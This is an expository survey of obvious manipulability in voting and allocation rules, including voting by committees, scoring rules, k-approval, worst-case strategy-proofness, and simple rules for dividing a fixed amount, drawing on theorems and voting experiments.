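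Barberà and colleagues proved that these are exactly the onto rules that are strategy-proof for separable preferences. A preference is separable if adding a good object makes a set better and adding a bad one makes it worse, whatever else is in the set. A voter can then support each object she considers good without knowing which others will win.

Hiring decisions can easily break this condition. *Comparing Voting by Committees According to Their Manipulability* (Arribillaga and Massó, 2017) gives the example of a member of an academic department who thinks $x$ and $y$ are the two best candidates, but they work in similar areas. For the sake of diversity, she would rather hire only $x$ and $z$ than all three.

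When voters may have any preferences over subsets, a non-dictatorial rule of this kind satisfies NOM if and only if no voter has a veto over any subset. So no voter can force any object in or keep any object out on her own. Forcing an object in counts as a veto because it excludes every subset that lacks the object. For voting by quota with $n$ voters, each quota must be between $2$ and $n-1$. With three voters, only majority voting on each object satisfies NOM, and with two voters, no choice of quotas does.

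If no voter can decide alone whether any object is chosen, the others can bring about any subset of objects by all naming it. Every option set then contains all subsets, so the rule is not obviously manipulable.

For the converse, suppose the rule satisfies NOM and voter $i$ can keep $x$ out by not supporting it. She can then veto $\{x\}$, and NOM requires this veto to be strong. Let $z$ be another object, and suppose she names $\{x, z\}$ while everyone else names $\{x\}$. Everyone supports $x$, so it wins, and because her veto of $\{x\}$ is strong, $z$ must win too. She can therefore make $z$ win even when no other voter supports it.

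She can also veto $\{x, z\}$. If she names $\{x\}$ and the others name $\{x, z\}$, the outcome contains $x$ but cannot be $\{x, z\}$, so she can also keep $z$ out. By the same argument with $x$ and $z$ exchanged, she can force $x$ in. She therefore decides on every object and is a dictator. A similar argument applies if she starts with the power to force an object in.

Suppose three people are voting on whether to hire two candidates, $x$ and $z$. Hiring $x$ requires all three votes, and hiring $z$ requires two. One voter values $x$ only as a collaborator for $z$, so she ranks hiring both first, only $z$ second, nobody third and only $x$ last. If she truthfully supports both, all four outcomes are possible, including her worst. If she supports only $z$, then $x$ cannot be hired, and her worst possible outcome is that nobody is hired. The unanimity requirement for $x$ therefore gives her an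 obvious manipulation.

### Other measures of manipulability

The result on quotas surprised Arribillaga and Bonifacio, because quotas of $1$ and $n$ do best by other measures. Arribillaga and Massó treat rule A as at least as manipulable as rule B if every true preference that gives a voter some opportunity to gain by lying under B also gives her one under A. By this criterion, rules whose quotas all lie strictly between $1$ and $n$ are equally manipulable and the most manipulable of all quota rules, while no quota rule is less manipulable than one whose quotas are all $1$ or $n$. An earlier paper, *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability* (Arribillaga and Massó, 2016), likewise places the ordinary median among the most manipulable median voter schemes.

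Under a quota of $1$ or $n$, a voter's report excludes some outcomes, so she could gain by lying under fewer preferences. But she can also use her report to exclude a bad outcome. If all quotas are strictly between $1$ and $n$, every outcome remains possible whatever she reports. She could then gain by lying under more preferences, but she can't recognise this from her option sets. The criterion of Arribillaga and Massó therefore seems more relevant when voters know a lot about each other, and NOM when they know almost nothing.

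In *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, Yoshimura (2026) covers the cases in between by asking how many other ballots a voter must know before she can manipulate safely, meaning that her lie might help and cannot hurt, whatever the unknown ballots contain. Under the status quo rule, one ballot can be enough. If a voter who ranks $x$ first, $y$ second and $a$ last learns that someone has named $y$, she knows that $x$ cannot win. Naming $x$ would then lead to $a$, while naming $y$ would lead to $y$ or $a$. Yet Yoshimura cites a 2007 result that, when there are more voters than alternatives, the status quo rule has the fewest manipulable profiles of any onto, tops-only rule that treats voters alike.

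For a median voter scheme, the number of ballots a voter needs to know for a safe manipulation is one more than the number of fixed ballots at $a$ or at $b$, whichever is smaller. For voting by quota with $n$ voters, it is the smallest value of $q$ or $n-q+1$ over all objects, where $q$ is an object's quota. A quota rule therefore satisfies NOM exactly when a voter needs to know at least two ballots. But NOM does not distinguish between the rules that pass. With nine voters, a quota of 2 for every object and a quota of 5 for every object both satisfy NOM. A safe manipulation may require only two known ballots under the first rule, but always requires at least five under the second.

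Outside these families, a rule can do well by Yoshimura's measure and still fail NOM. Suppose three voters choose among $a$, $b$ and $c$. If anyone names $b$, it wins. Otherwise $a$ wins if at least two voters name it, and $c$ wins if not. A voter who ranks the alternatives $a$, $b$, $c$ can guarantee $b$ by naming it, while truthfully naming $a$ may lead to $c$, so she has an obvious manipulation. But if both of the others name $a$, the lie gives her $b$ when the truth would have given her $a$. Under this rule, no voter has a safe manipulation until she knows both of the other ballots.

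## Voting rules that use whole rankings

Many familiar voting rules use more than each voter's first choice. Borda's rule, for instance, gives a candidate $m-1$ points for each first place, $m-2$ for each second place, and so on down to 0 for each last place, where $m$ is the number of candidates. In *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules*, Aziz and Lam applied Troyan and Morrill's test to voting for the first time and found that most well-known rules of this kind pass. Ikeda later took this as a sign that the test is too weak.

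### Rules without vetoes

Aziz and Lam start from a sufficient condition:

*If no voter can veto any candidate, the rule satisfies NOM.*

Without vetoes, every option set contains every candidate, so no lie can change a voter's best or worst case. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022) showed that a tops-only rule can have vetoes and still not be obviously manipulable, as long as all the vetoes are strong.

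A rule has no vetoes if it elects any candidate whom all voters but one rank first, because the other voters can then elect any candidate by all ranking that candidate first. With at least three voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule meets this condition. Such a rule elects the candidate who beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, whenever there is one, and a candidate whom $n-1$ voters rank first wins each of these contests by at least $n-1$ votes to 1.

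The argument also applies to instant runoff, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. It applies to plurality with a runoff between the two leading candidates too. Under both rules, $n-1$ voters form a majority and can elect any candidate they all rank first.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a candidate $s_j$ points for each ballot that ranks her in position $j$, with $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots \geq s_m$ and $s_1 > s_m$. The candidate with the most points wins, and a fixed order breaks ties. Subtracting the same number from every $s_j$ does not change the winner, so we can set $s_m = 0$.

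Suppose $n-1$ voters rank $x$ first. Then $x$ has at least $(n-1)s_1$ points, while a rival has at most $(n-1)s_2 + s_1$. It follows that $x$ wins, and that the rule satisfies NOM, if

$$n > \frac{s_1}{s_1 - s_2} + 1.$$

For plurality, the condition holds when there are at least three voters. For Borda's rule, $s_1 = m-1$ and $s_1 - s_2 = 1$, so the condition is $n > m$. It fails with three voters and four candidates. If two voters report $a, b, c, d$ and the third reports $b, c, d, a$, then $b$ gets 7 points and $a$ gets 6.

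The two voters could still have elected $a$ with different lower rankings. If both report $a, d, c, b$, the reverse of the third voter's ballot, $a$ wins with 6 points against 5 for $d$. Aziz and Lam use such reversed ballots to prove that Borda's rule satisfies NOM with three or more voters.

Their proof works for every scoring rule with strictly decreasing scores in which the drop from one position to the next never grows as one moves down the ballot. If the others reverse a voter's ballot, her last-ranked candidate gets $(n-1)s_1$ points and the candidate in position $j$ gets $s_j + (n-1)s_{m+1-j}$. The last-ranked candidate therefore wins if

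$$(n-1)(s_1 - s_{m+1-j}) > s_j \quad \text{for every } j < m.$$

The difference $s_1 - s_{m+1-j}$ is the sum of the top $m-j$ drops, and $s_j$ is the sum of the bottom $m-j$ drops. The first sum is at least as large as the second, and the factor $n-1$ is at least 2, so the inequality holds.

The other voters can also elect a candidate $x$ whom she ranks higher. They reverse the ballot she would have cast if $x$ and her last-ranked candidate had swapped places. Her actual ballot gives $x$ more points than that hypothetical ballot would, and her last-ranked candidate fewer, so $x$ still wins. She therefore has no veto. The theorem also covers the Dowdall rule, used in Nauru, which awards 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

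A scoring rule can fail non-obvious manipulability if the gaps between successive scores grow towards the bottom of the ranking. Take three voters, candidates $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, alphabetical tie-breaking and the scores 6, 5, 4 and 0. Suppose a voter truthfully reports $a, b, d, c$. If the others report $c, a, d, b$ and $c, b, d, a$, the totals are 11 for $a$, 10 for $b$ and 12 each for $c$ and $d$. Her last choice, $c$, wins the tie.

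She can prevent this by reporting $a, d, b, c$. If both others rank $c$ first, $c$ has 12 points, and their ballots give $a$, $b$ and $d$ a total of 18 points. Any of these three that receives at least 8 of those points now finishes ahead of $c$. At least one of them must, because the next smaller amount a candidate can receive is 5, and three candidates with at most 5 points each would have at most 15 in total. If one of the others ranks $c$ lower, $c$ has at most 11 points. The remaining candidates then share at least 34, so one of them has at least 12. Since $c$ cannot win in either case, the lie is an obvious manipulation.

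### Approving $k$ candidates

Under $k$-approval, each voter approves her $k$ highest-ranked candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Equivalently, each voter rejects the other $m-k$ candidates, and the candidate with the fewest rejections wins. The rule is plurality if $k = 1$. It is anti-plurality if $k = m-1$, since each voter then rejects only her last choice.

Aziz and Lam proved that, with at least three voters and a fixed order for breaking ties, $k$-approval is obviously manipulable if and only if

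$$n \leq \frac{m-2}{m-k}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad n(m-k) \leq m-2.$$

The left side of the second inequality is the total number of rejections. If it is at most $m-2$, at least two candidates receive no rejections, and the tie-break determines which of them wins.

For example, three committee members award a prize to one of five candidates, $a$ to $e$. Each member rejects one candidate, and the one with the fewest rejections wins, with ties going to the earliest letter. One member's ranking is $b, c, d, a, e$. If she truthfully rejects $e$, the possible winners are $a$, $b$ and $c$, because the other two members can reject at most two of these three. If she rejects $a$ instead, the possible winners are $b$, $c$ and $d$. Her worst case improves from $a$ to $d$, so the manipulation is obvious.

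Her truthful vote was wasted because $e$ could not have won. Three rejections always leave at least two candidates unrejected, and $e$ loses every tie. In general, $k$-approval fails NOM exactly when the candidate last in the tie-break order can never win. It therefore satisfies NOM exactly when it is onto.

Adding a fourth member removes the problem. The other three can now reject any three candidates, so they can elect anyone she does not reject. If she rejects $a$, they can elect $e$ by rejecting $b$, $c$ and $d$. She can still veto one candidate, but vetoing her true last choice protects her at least as well as any other veto.

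The result also depends on predictable tie-breaking. Aziz and Lam show that every scoring rule satisfies NOM if a lottery breaks ties and gives each tied candidate some chance of winning. In the three-member committee, a voter who rejects $a$ would then risk $e$ winning.

Sometimes a lie improves the best case too. If a member ranks the candidates $d, c, b, a, e$, the best outcome she can get by truthfully rejecting $e$ is $c$, but she can get $d$ by rejecting $a$. For scoring rules, Aziz and Lam prove that every preference with a best-case obvious manipulation also has a worst-case one.

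### Finding obvious manipulations

One can compute a voter's option set by fixing her ballot and checking, for each candidate, whether the other $n-1$ voters could together elect that candidate. Computer scientists have studied this as the coalitional manipulation problem, and Aziz and Lam use it to search for obvious manipulations. For the best case, they compare her favorite among the candidates the others can elect when she votes truthfully with her favorite among the candidates who can win under any combination of ballots.

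For the worst case, they construct one misreport and check whether it rules out every candidate no better than the worst truthful outcome. It ranks the acceptable candidates above the unacceptable ones, with those favoured by the tie-break placed first among the acceptable candidates and last among the unacceptable ones.

Aziz and Lam present this as a method for all scoring rules, but it fails in the example with scores 6, 5, 4 and 0. The only unacceptable candidate is $c$, so the method produces the ballot $a, b, d, c$. This is the voter's true ranking, under which $c$ can still win, so the method misses the obvious manipulation $a, d, b, c$. The method works for $k$-approval, where the order among approved candidates has no effect. A known greedy algorithm solves the coalitional problem for $k$-approval in polynomial time, so one can find obvious manipulations of that rule quickly.

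Aziz and Lam used this to measure how many preferences admit an obvious manipulation. For each combination of $n$, $m$ and $k$, they generated one million random rankings. They did not need to generate the other voters' ballots, since an option set accounts for every combination of ballots those voters could cast. With three voters and 26 candidates, the shares of rankings that admitted an obvious manipulation were as follows.

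| Candidates each voter rejects | Share of rankings with an obvious manipulation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 6 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |
| 8 | 29% |
| 9 | 0% |

The share rises at first because a voter with more rejections can exclude more candidates. But the other voters also get more rejections, and with nine per ballot they can elect any candidate the voter approves.

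For anti-plurality, we can calculate the share exactly. Only the first $n+1$ candidates in the tie-break order can ever win. A voter has an obvious manipulation if her last choice is not among them and her least favourite among them is not the one in position $n+1$. The share is therefore

$$\left(1 - \frac{n+1}{m}\right)\frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{m}$$

as long as $n \leq m-2$. This gives 63% for three voters and 26 candidates, as in the simulation. With 15 candidates, the share falls from 55% for three voters to 6% for 13 voters and is zero from 14 voters onwards. For elections with more voters than candidates, NOM therefore excludes no $k$-approval rule at all.

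### The objection that NOM is too weak

Ikeda objects that voters can easily manipulate rules such as plurality and Borda's, and often do. If such rules satisfy NOM, the condition cannot explain why people manipulate some voting rules more than others.

Borda's rule is the clearest case. *Voting for Compromises* (Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, 2022) describes the usual strategy, which is to rank the strongest rival of one's favourite last, whatever one thinks of that rival. In Green-Armytage's simulations (*Strategic Voting and Nomination*, 2013), Borda's rule was among the most vulnerable to strategic voting, and instant runoff, which he calls Hare, was the least vulnerable.

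In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how hard it is to learn to manipulate a voting rule. They trained over 100,000 neural networks to cast a single ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks received only partial information, such as which candidate would win each head-to-head contest. They learned to manipulate Borda's rule profitably but had little success against instant runoff, which a manipulator with full information could exploit. Overall, two Condorcet-consistent rules, Minimax and Split Cycle, were the hardest to manipulate.

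All eight rules in that study satisfy NOM with the numbers of voters used, so NOM does not distinguish the easiest to manipulate from the hardest. But the networks had information about the other ballots, which the person in Troyan and Morrill's theorem lacks. A voter must know who the strongest rival is to rank that rival last. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, note that truthful voting is optimal under Borda's rule for someone who considers all of the others' possible ballots equally likely.

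NOM may therefore classify Borda's rule correctly when voters know nothing about each other. Arribillaga and colleagues show that, with four voters and three candidates, the rule resists obvious manipulations even by coalitions. Ikeda's objection is more convincing as a criticism of the assumption that voters have no information. He considers that assumption reasonable for matching and auctions but not for elections with opinion polls.

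### Worst-case strategy-proofness

Ikeda proposes a stricter condition for voters who expect a bad result. Suppose polls suggest that a voter's truthful ballot will lead to the worst outcome it can have. She has little to lose by trying something else. A rule is worst-case strategy-proof if this never helps. Formally, for every true preference $P_i$, every lie $P'_i$ and every list $P_{-i}$ such that $f(P_i, P_{-i}) = W(P_i, O(P_i))$,

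$$f(P_i, P_{-i}) \; R_i \; f(P'_i, P_{-i}).$$

Strategy-proofness requires the same comparison for every list, so it implies worst-case strategy-proofness.

Ikeda's worst-case strategy-proofness in turn implies NOM-worst. Take a list against which the truth produces its worst outcome $w$. By assumption, any lie produces something no better than $w$ against that list, so the lie's worst outcome is no better than $w$ either, as NOM-worst requires. NOM-worst only requires the lie to do this badly against some list, while Ikeda's condition requires it against every list that is worst for the truth.

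For tops-only rules, Ikeda's condition is as strong as strategy-proofness, for the same reason that regret-free truth-telling is. If a lie ever helps a voter, it also helps a voter with the same first choice who ranks the truthful winner last. That winner is the second voter's worst possible outcome, so the rule fails the condition.

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, an onto, tops-only rule for three or more candidates can therefore satisfy Ikeda's condition only if it is dictatorial. With two candidates, every rule is tops-only, so the perverse rule that elects the candidate with fewer votes fails this stricter condition even though it satisfies NOM.

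### Which scoring rules pass

An election with three voters shows why plurality, Borda's rule and the Dowdall rule fail. The voters report $a, b, c$; $b, c, a$; and $c, a, b$, and ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. Any scoring rule for three candidates is equivalent to one with scores $(1, t, 0)$ for some $t$ between 0 and 1. Plurality has $t = 0$, the Dowdall rule $t = \tfrac14$, Borda's rule $t = \tfrac12$ and anti-plurality $t = 1$.

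| Voter 2's report | Points for $a$ | Points for $b$ | Points for $c$ | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b, c, a$ (truth) | $1+t$ | $1+t$ | $1+t$ | $a$ |
| $c, b, a$ (lie) | $1+t$ | $2t$ | $2$ | $c$ if $t < 1$ |

If voter 2 is truthful, her last choice wins. She can elect her second choice instead by swapping her top two candidates, unless the rule is anti-plurality.

Ikeda proves that plurality fails for all numbers of voters from three upwards, whatever procedure breaks the ties, and that Borda's rule and the Dowdall rule fail even with two voters. If a fixed order breaks ties and there are at least as many voters as candidates, no scoring rule other than anti-plurality is worst-case strategy-proof. Anti-plurality passes if and only if

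$$n \geq 2m - 1.$$

With three candidates, it therefore needs five voters. Suppose there are only four, and one of them ranks the candidates $b, a, c$. If she rejects $c$, then $c$ could win only if the others rejected $a$ and $b$ at least twice each, since $c$ loses ties. The other three voters cast only three rejections in total, so her worst outcome is $a$. This occurs, for example, if they all reject $c$ too, which leaves $a$ and $b$ tied. She could then elect $b$ by rejecting $a$ instead.

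This lie is not an obvious manipulation. If she no longer rejects $c$ and someone else rejects $b$, then $c$ may win.

With five voters, the other four can reject $a$ and $b$ twice each, so $c$ can win even if she rejects it. Her worst outcome is now her last choice. Whenever $c$ wins despite her rejection, it would also win if she rejected another candidate, because $c$ would have one fewer rejection and the other candidate one more. The same reasoning works for $m$ candidates if the other $n-1$ voters can reject each of the other $m-1$ candidates twice, which gives Ikeda's bound.

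Aziz and Lam's condition for anti-plurality is weaker than Ikeda's. For $k = m-1$, it requires only $n \geq m-1$, which ensures that every candidate the voter doesn't reject can win. A voter who rejects someone other than her last choice therefore risks getting her last choice. Ikeda's bound ensures that her last choice can win even if she rejects it.

| Number of voters | NOM | Worst-case strategy-proof | With five candidates |
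|---|---|---|---|
| at most $m-2$ | no | no | 3 voters |
| $m-1$ to $2m-2$ | yes | no | 4 to 8 voters |
| at least $2m-1$ | yes | yes | 9 or more voters |

Adding the fifth voter probably does not make anti-plurality safer. If the other four reject $c$, the voter who ranks $b, a, c$ can still replace $a$ with $b$ by lying. This manipulation no longer counts under Ikeda's condition because $a$ is no longer her worst possible outcome. If all five voters have this ranking and vote truthfully, they all reject $c$ and $a$ wins the tie, although they all prefer $b$. Ikeda acknowledges that the rule is inefficient.

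*How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) ranks the rules differently. It measures how many extra copies of a voter's truthful ballot would have the same effect as one lie. This number is unbounded for every scoring rule with $s_1 = s_2$, which includes anti-plurality with three or more candidates. In the five-voter example, no number of extra ballots $b, a, c$ would elect $b$, since each gives a point to both $a$ and $b$. By this measure, plurality and Borda's rule are among the least manipulable scoring rules.

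Ikeda's condition also does little to separate Borda's rule from the rules that resisted manipulation by the neural networks. In the three-voter election above, whichever candidate wins is the last choice of one voter. If that voter swaps her top two candidates, her second choice gets two of the three first places. Every rule that elects a candidate with a majority of first places, including instant runoff and all Condorcet-consistent rules, therefore fails the condition for three voters and three candidates. Nearly all the familiar rules satisfy NOM but fail worst-case strategy-proofness.

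### Evidence from Borda elections

Ikeda justifies the focus on worst cases partly with behavioural evidence, particularly an experiment by Kube and Puppe. They recruited 144 people in Bonn, almost all of them students, to vote in committees of three under Borda's rule. One member of each committee, the informed voter, knew the preferences of the other two, who knew only their own.

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
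|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed voter | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
| Second voter | $b$ | $a$ | $c$ | $d$ |
| Third voter | $c$ | $b$ | $a$ | $d$ |

Each ballot gave 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. If all three voted truthfully, $b$ won with 10 points against 9 for $a$. The informed voter could elect $a$ by reporting $a, d, c, b$, which reduced $b$ to 8 points. This would have raised her payoff from 9 to 14 experimental currency units. For her, $c$ was worth 3 units and $d$ nothing.

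In two treatments, informed voters had to vote without seeing the other ballots, and only 11% and 17% of them tried to elect $a$. In two more treatments, they saw the other ballots first and so knew exactly what would work, but only about half of those who could gain by lying did so.

Kube and Puppe also found an unexpected kind of misreport. Among informed voters who had not seen the ballots, 47% moved $b$, their second choice, to the top. If the others vote truthfully, $b$ wins either way, but this misreport increases its lead from one point to three. In a questionnaire, many explained that they wanted to avoid their third or fourth choice in case the others voted unpredictably.

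Ikeda cites this as evidence that voters lie more often to avoid the worst outcome than to obtain a better one. The results partly fit this claim, since many informed voters gave up a chance of $a$ for protection against $c$ and $d$. But they expected $b$, their second choice, to win if they voted truthfully. Worst-case strategy-proofness concerns voters who expect the worst possible outcome, and the experiment was not designed to put anyone in that position, so it supports Ikeda's condition only indirectly.

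The experiment also lends some support to NOM. In a later treatment with 96 new participants, everyone knew only their own preferences. Of those in the informed voter's former role, 81% voted truthfully under Borda's rule, compared with 31% of the informed voters in the original treatments. This is what one would expect if people without information could not recognise a profitable lie. Kube and Puppe suspect that some of the others lied because they had come to take part in an experiment and wanted to do something.

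Kube and Puppe studied only Borda's rule, so their results can't show whether people misreport more under it than under other rules. *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compared Borda's rule with plurality and with approval voting, which lets voters approve any number of candidates. Participants departed from truthful voting most under Borda's rule and least under plurality, but they were least likely to choose the best response under Borda's rule. Neither NOM nor worst-case strategy-proofness predicts this difference between Borda's rule and plurality.

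The other studies that Ikeda cites are less direct. By his account, one found high turnout among people trying to stop an "evil" candidate, and another found that voters give more weight to negative information. These findings concern turnout and attitudes, and people can vote against a candidate they dislike without misreporting their preferences. A third study, based on surveys from real elections, does concern misreporting, and found that people who like taking risks are more likely to vote strategically. This fits Ikeda's argument that voters take risks when they expect to lose.

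Frequent misreporting does not always change who wins. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier ran three experiments with a total of 5,820 participants. Participants knew the preferences of everyone in their electorate, and a large fraction voted strategically in each experiment. In one set of six-person elections, each of three options favoured a different pair of voters, and a fourth gave everyone the same payoff. Under Borda's rule, the equal-payoff option would have won if everyone had voted truthfully, and it won 96.7% of the actual elections.

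## Dividing a fixed amount among people with ideal shares

The outcome-by-outcome version of the test comes from a problem in which each person receives her own share instead of a common outcome. Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, describes partners who must split a fixed amount of work and earn in proportion to the work they do. Each partner has an ideal amount of work, since doing less would earn her too little and doing more would leave her too little free time. The ideal amounts may add up to more or less than the amount available. Thomson (2014), in *Fully allocating a commodity among agents with single-peaked preferences*, adds the example of a market in which the price cannot adjust, so someone has to ration the good.

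Let $\Omega$ be the amount and $n$ the number of people. Person $i$ has a single-peaked preference over her own share, and her peak $p_i$ is her ideal amount. A rule chooses shares $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that add up to exactly $\Omega$, so if the peaks sum to less than $\Omega$, someone must get more than she wants.

If the peaks sum to at least $\Omega$, a division is efficient exactly when nobody receives more than her peak. If they sum to at most $\Omega$, it is efficient exactly when nobody receives less. In any other division, one person has too much and another too little, so moving a small amount from the first to the second would help both.

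### Three rules

The uniform rule sets one limit $\lambda$ for everybody, chosen so that the shares add up to $\Omega$. Each person receives $\min\{p_i, \lambda\}$ if the peaks sum to at least $\Omega$, and $\max\{p_i, \lambda\}$ otherwise.

The constrained equal-distance rule gives everyone a share equally far from her peak, except where that would make a share negative. When there is too little, each person receives $\max\{p_i - d, 0\}$, and when there is too much, she receives $p_i + d$, with $d$ again chosen so that the shares add up to the amount available.

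The proportional rule gives each person $p_i\,\Omega / \sum_j p_j$, or an equal share if all peaks are zero.

Suppose three people with peaks 2, 6 and 10 divide an amount of 12. Thomson explains the uniform rule by letting the amount grow from zero. Everyone receives the same until each has 2, which uses 6 units. Person 1 then stops receiving more, and the other two split the remaining 6 equally, so the outcome is $(2, 5, 5)$. The equal-distance rule subtracts 2 from each peak and gives $(0, 4, 8)$. The proportional rule gives everyone two thirds of her peak, or about $(1.33, 4, 6.67)$.

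The uniform rule is strategy-proof. Person 2 would like more than 5, but she still gets 5 if she reports a higher peak, and she gets less if she reports a peak below 5. Sprumont proved that the uniform rule is the only efficient and strategy-proof rule that is anonymous (ignores people's names). According to Thomson's survey, almost every approach to the problem, whether based on fairness or incentives, leads to the uniform rule.

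Thomson also records the objection that, when there is too little to go around, the rule fully satisfies the people with the lowest peaks and ignores all differences among the rest. Person 3 wants 4 units more than person 2 but receives the same amount. Someone who finds this unfair has a reason to look beyond strategy-proof rules.

### Why equal distance and proportionality fail

Only the worst-case half of NOM matters for efficient rules in this problem. Suppose a truthful person's peak is at most $\Omega$ and the others' peaks add up to exactly what remains after she receives hers. An efficient rule must then give each person their own peak. Her best case when she tells the truth is therefore her ideal share, and no lie can improve on it.

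Arribillaga and Bonifacio use an example to show that the equal-distance rule fails the worst-case half. Two people divide an amount of 1. Person 1 has a peak of $\tfrac13$ and likes 0 at least as much as $\tfrac12$. If she reports truthfully and person 2 reports a peak of 0, the amount exceeds the sum of the peaks by $\tfrac23$. Each person then gets $\tfrac13$ more than their reported peak, so person 1 gets $\tfrac23$. If she reports a peak of 0 instead, she never gets more than $\tfrac12$, because person 2 always gets at least as much as she does.

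| | Truth: peak $\tfrac13$ | Lie: peak 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-distance rule | $[0, \tfrac23]$ | $[0, \tfrac12]$ |
| Proportional rule | $(0, 1]$ | $\{0, \tfrac12\}$ |

Every amount from 0 to $\tfrac12$ is at least as good for her as $\tfrac12$, and $\tfrac12$ is better than $\tfrac23$. Every outcome of the lie is therefore better than $\tfrac23$, which she could receive if she told the truth, so the manipulation is obvious. The same lie works under the proportional rule, where she could receive the whole amount if she told the truth.

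The lie is obvious only because she would rather get too little than too much. If she liked $\tfrac23$ better than 0, her worst case under the equal-distance rule would be 0 whether or not she lied.

### Simple rules

Arribillaga and Bonifacio then describe a large family of rules, called simple, that are not obviously manipulable. The benchmark is equal division, $\Omega/n$. When there is too little, a simple rule gives everyone who asks for at most $\Omega/n$ her peak. When there is too much, it gives everyone who asks for at least $\Omega/n$ her peak. In both cases, everyone else gets an amount between $\Omega/n$ and her peak. The rule must also be own-peak-only, meaning that a person's share does not change if her preference changes but her peak stays the same.

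One can carry out such a rule in two steps. In the example with 12 units, equal division gives each person 4. Person 1 asks for 2 and gets it. The other two provisionally receive 4 each, which leaves 2 units. Person 2 wants 2 more and person 3 wants 6 more, so they have claims of 2 and 6 on the remaining units. Dividing those units is a claims problem, like dividing a bankrupt firm's assets among its creditors, and each way of solving it gives a different simple rule.

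Equal awards give each of them 1 unit, which produces the uniform rule. Awards in proportion to the claims are 0.5 and 1.5. Equal losses would leave each claimant short by the same amount, except that nobody can receive a negative award. With a claim $c_i$ and a common loss $\lambda$, the award is $\max\{0, c_i - \lambda\}$. Here $\lambda$ is 4 and the awards are 0 and 2. (The preprint of Arribillaga and Bonifacio has a minimum in this formula where it needs a maximum, which would never give anyone a positive award.)

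| Rule | Peak 2 | Peak 6 | Peak 10 | NOM? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| Proportional simple | 2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | yes |
| Equal-distance simple | 2 | 4 | 6 | yes |
| Proportional | 1.33 | 4 | 6.67 | no |
| Equal-distance | 0 | 4 | 8 | no |

To prove that simple rules satisfy NOM, we first find the truthful option set. Take a person whose peak $p$ is above $\Omega/n$ but no more than $\Omega$. By the definition of a simple rule, she always receives an amount between $\Omega/n$ and $p$. She can also receive any amount $x$ in this range. If each of the others reports a peak of $(\Omega - x)/(n-1)$, which is at most $\Omega/n$, they all get their peaks and $x$ is left for her. Her option set is therefore $[\Omega/n, p]$. By the same argument, it is $[p, \Omega/n]$ if her peak is below $\Omega/n$.

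Since her preference is single-peaked, equal division is the worst outcome she can get by telling the truth. But equal division is also in the option set of every other report, so any lie can lead to an outcome no better than the worst outcome of telling the truth. No manipulation is therefore obvious.

The provisional equal share is essential. Suppose a rule gave person 1 her 2 units and split the remaining 10 in proportion to the other two peaks. Person 2 would get 3.75. If she reported a peak of 4 instead, she would get 4 whatever the others reported. Her true peak is 6, so she prefers 4 to 3.75, and reporting 4 would be an obvious manipulation.

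### How safe the new rules are

All the simple rules in the table except the uniform rule are manipulable. Under the proportional simple rule, person 2 gets 4.5 by telling the truth, but if she reports a peak of 10, her claim is as large as person 3's and she gets 5. The lie can backfire, because if the other two both reported peaks of 2, she would get her peak of 6 by telling the truth but 8 by lying.

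People who share a scarce good often know that it is scarce, and knowing this removes most of the risk of lying. Suppose person 2 knows that the other two want at least 12 units between them. A truthful report then gives her between 4 and 4.8 units, while reporting 10 gives her between 4 and about 5.7. For any such reports from the others, she never gets less by lying than by telling the truth. Her best case also improves, so the best-case half of the test now detects the lie. Under the uniform rule, she could not gain by lying even with this knowledge.

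If persons 2 and 3 each report the highest possible peak, 12, they get 5 each and person 1 keeps 2. None of the three can then gain by changing her report, and the uniform rule would choose the same division for the true peaks. Thomson proved that under several rules, including the equal-distance rule, the outcome is the uniform one whenever nobody can gain by changing her report alone. A designer who prefers the proportional simple rule for its fairness should therefore expect that advantage to last only while people report truthfully.

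### Which rules satisfy NOM

Simple rules guarantee equal division to anyone who asks for it. Arribillaga and Bonifacio call this the equal division guarantee and use it in their main theorem:

*A rule is own-peak-only, efficient and NOM and satisfies the equal division guarantee if and only if it is simple.*

We have already seen most of one direction. For the other, suppose there is too little to give everyone their peak. Efficiency then implies that nobody gets more than their peak. If the rule is not simple, some person with peak $p$ gets a share $x$ below both $p$ and $\Omega/n$. By reporting a peak of $\Omega/n$, she would get $\Omega/n$ whatever the others did. If $p$ is at least $\Omega/n$, she prefers this to $x$ because it is closer to her peak without exceeding it.

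If $p$ is below $\Omega/n$, she may or may not prefer $\Omega/n$ to $x$. But an own-peak-only rule also gives $x$ to a person with the same peak who does prefer $\Omega/n$, and that person has an obvious manipulation. The case of too much is symmetric.

The guarantee excludes some efficient and strategy-proof rules, such as a queue in which each person in turn takes what they want from what is left and the last person takes the remainder. Arribillaga and Bonifacio also prove a version for people who already own different amounts, in which each person's endowment replaces equal division as the benchmark.

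Ching proved in 1994 that only the uniform rule is efficient, strategy-proof and symmetric, where symmetry means that people with the same preference receive shares they like equally. With NOM in place of strategy-proofness, every symmetric way of solving claims problems provides a symmetric simple rule. Part of the difference comes from own-peak-onliness, which Sprumont derived from efficiency and strategy-proofness. If two preferences with the same peak led to different shares, both shares would lie on the same side of the peak, and a person whose true preference led to the worse share would report the other preference. NOM does not prevent this, so Arribillaga and Bonifacio have to assume own-peak-onliness.

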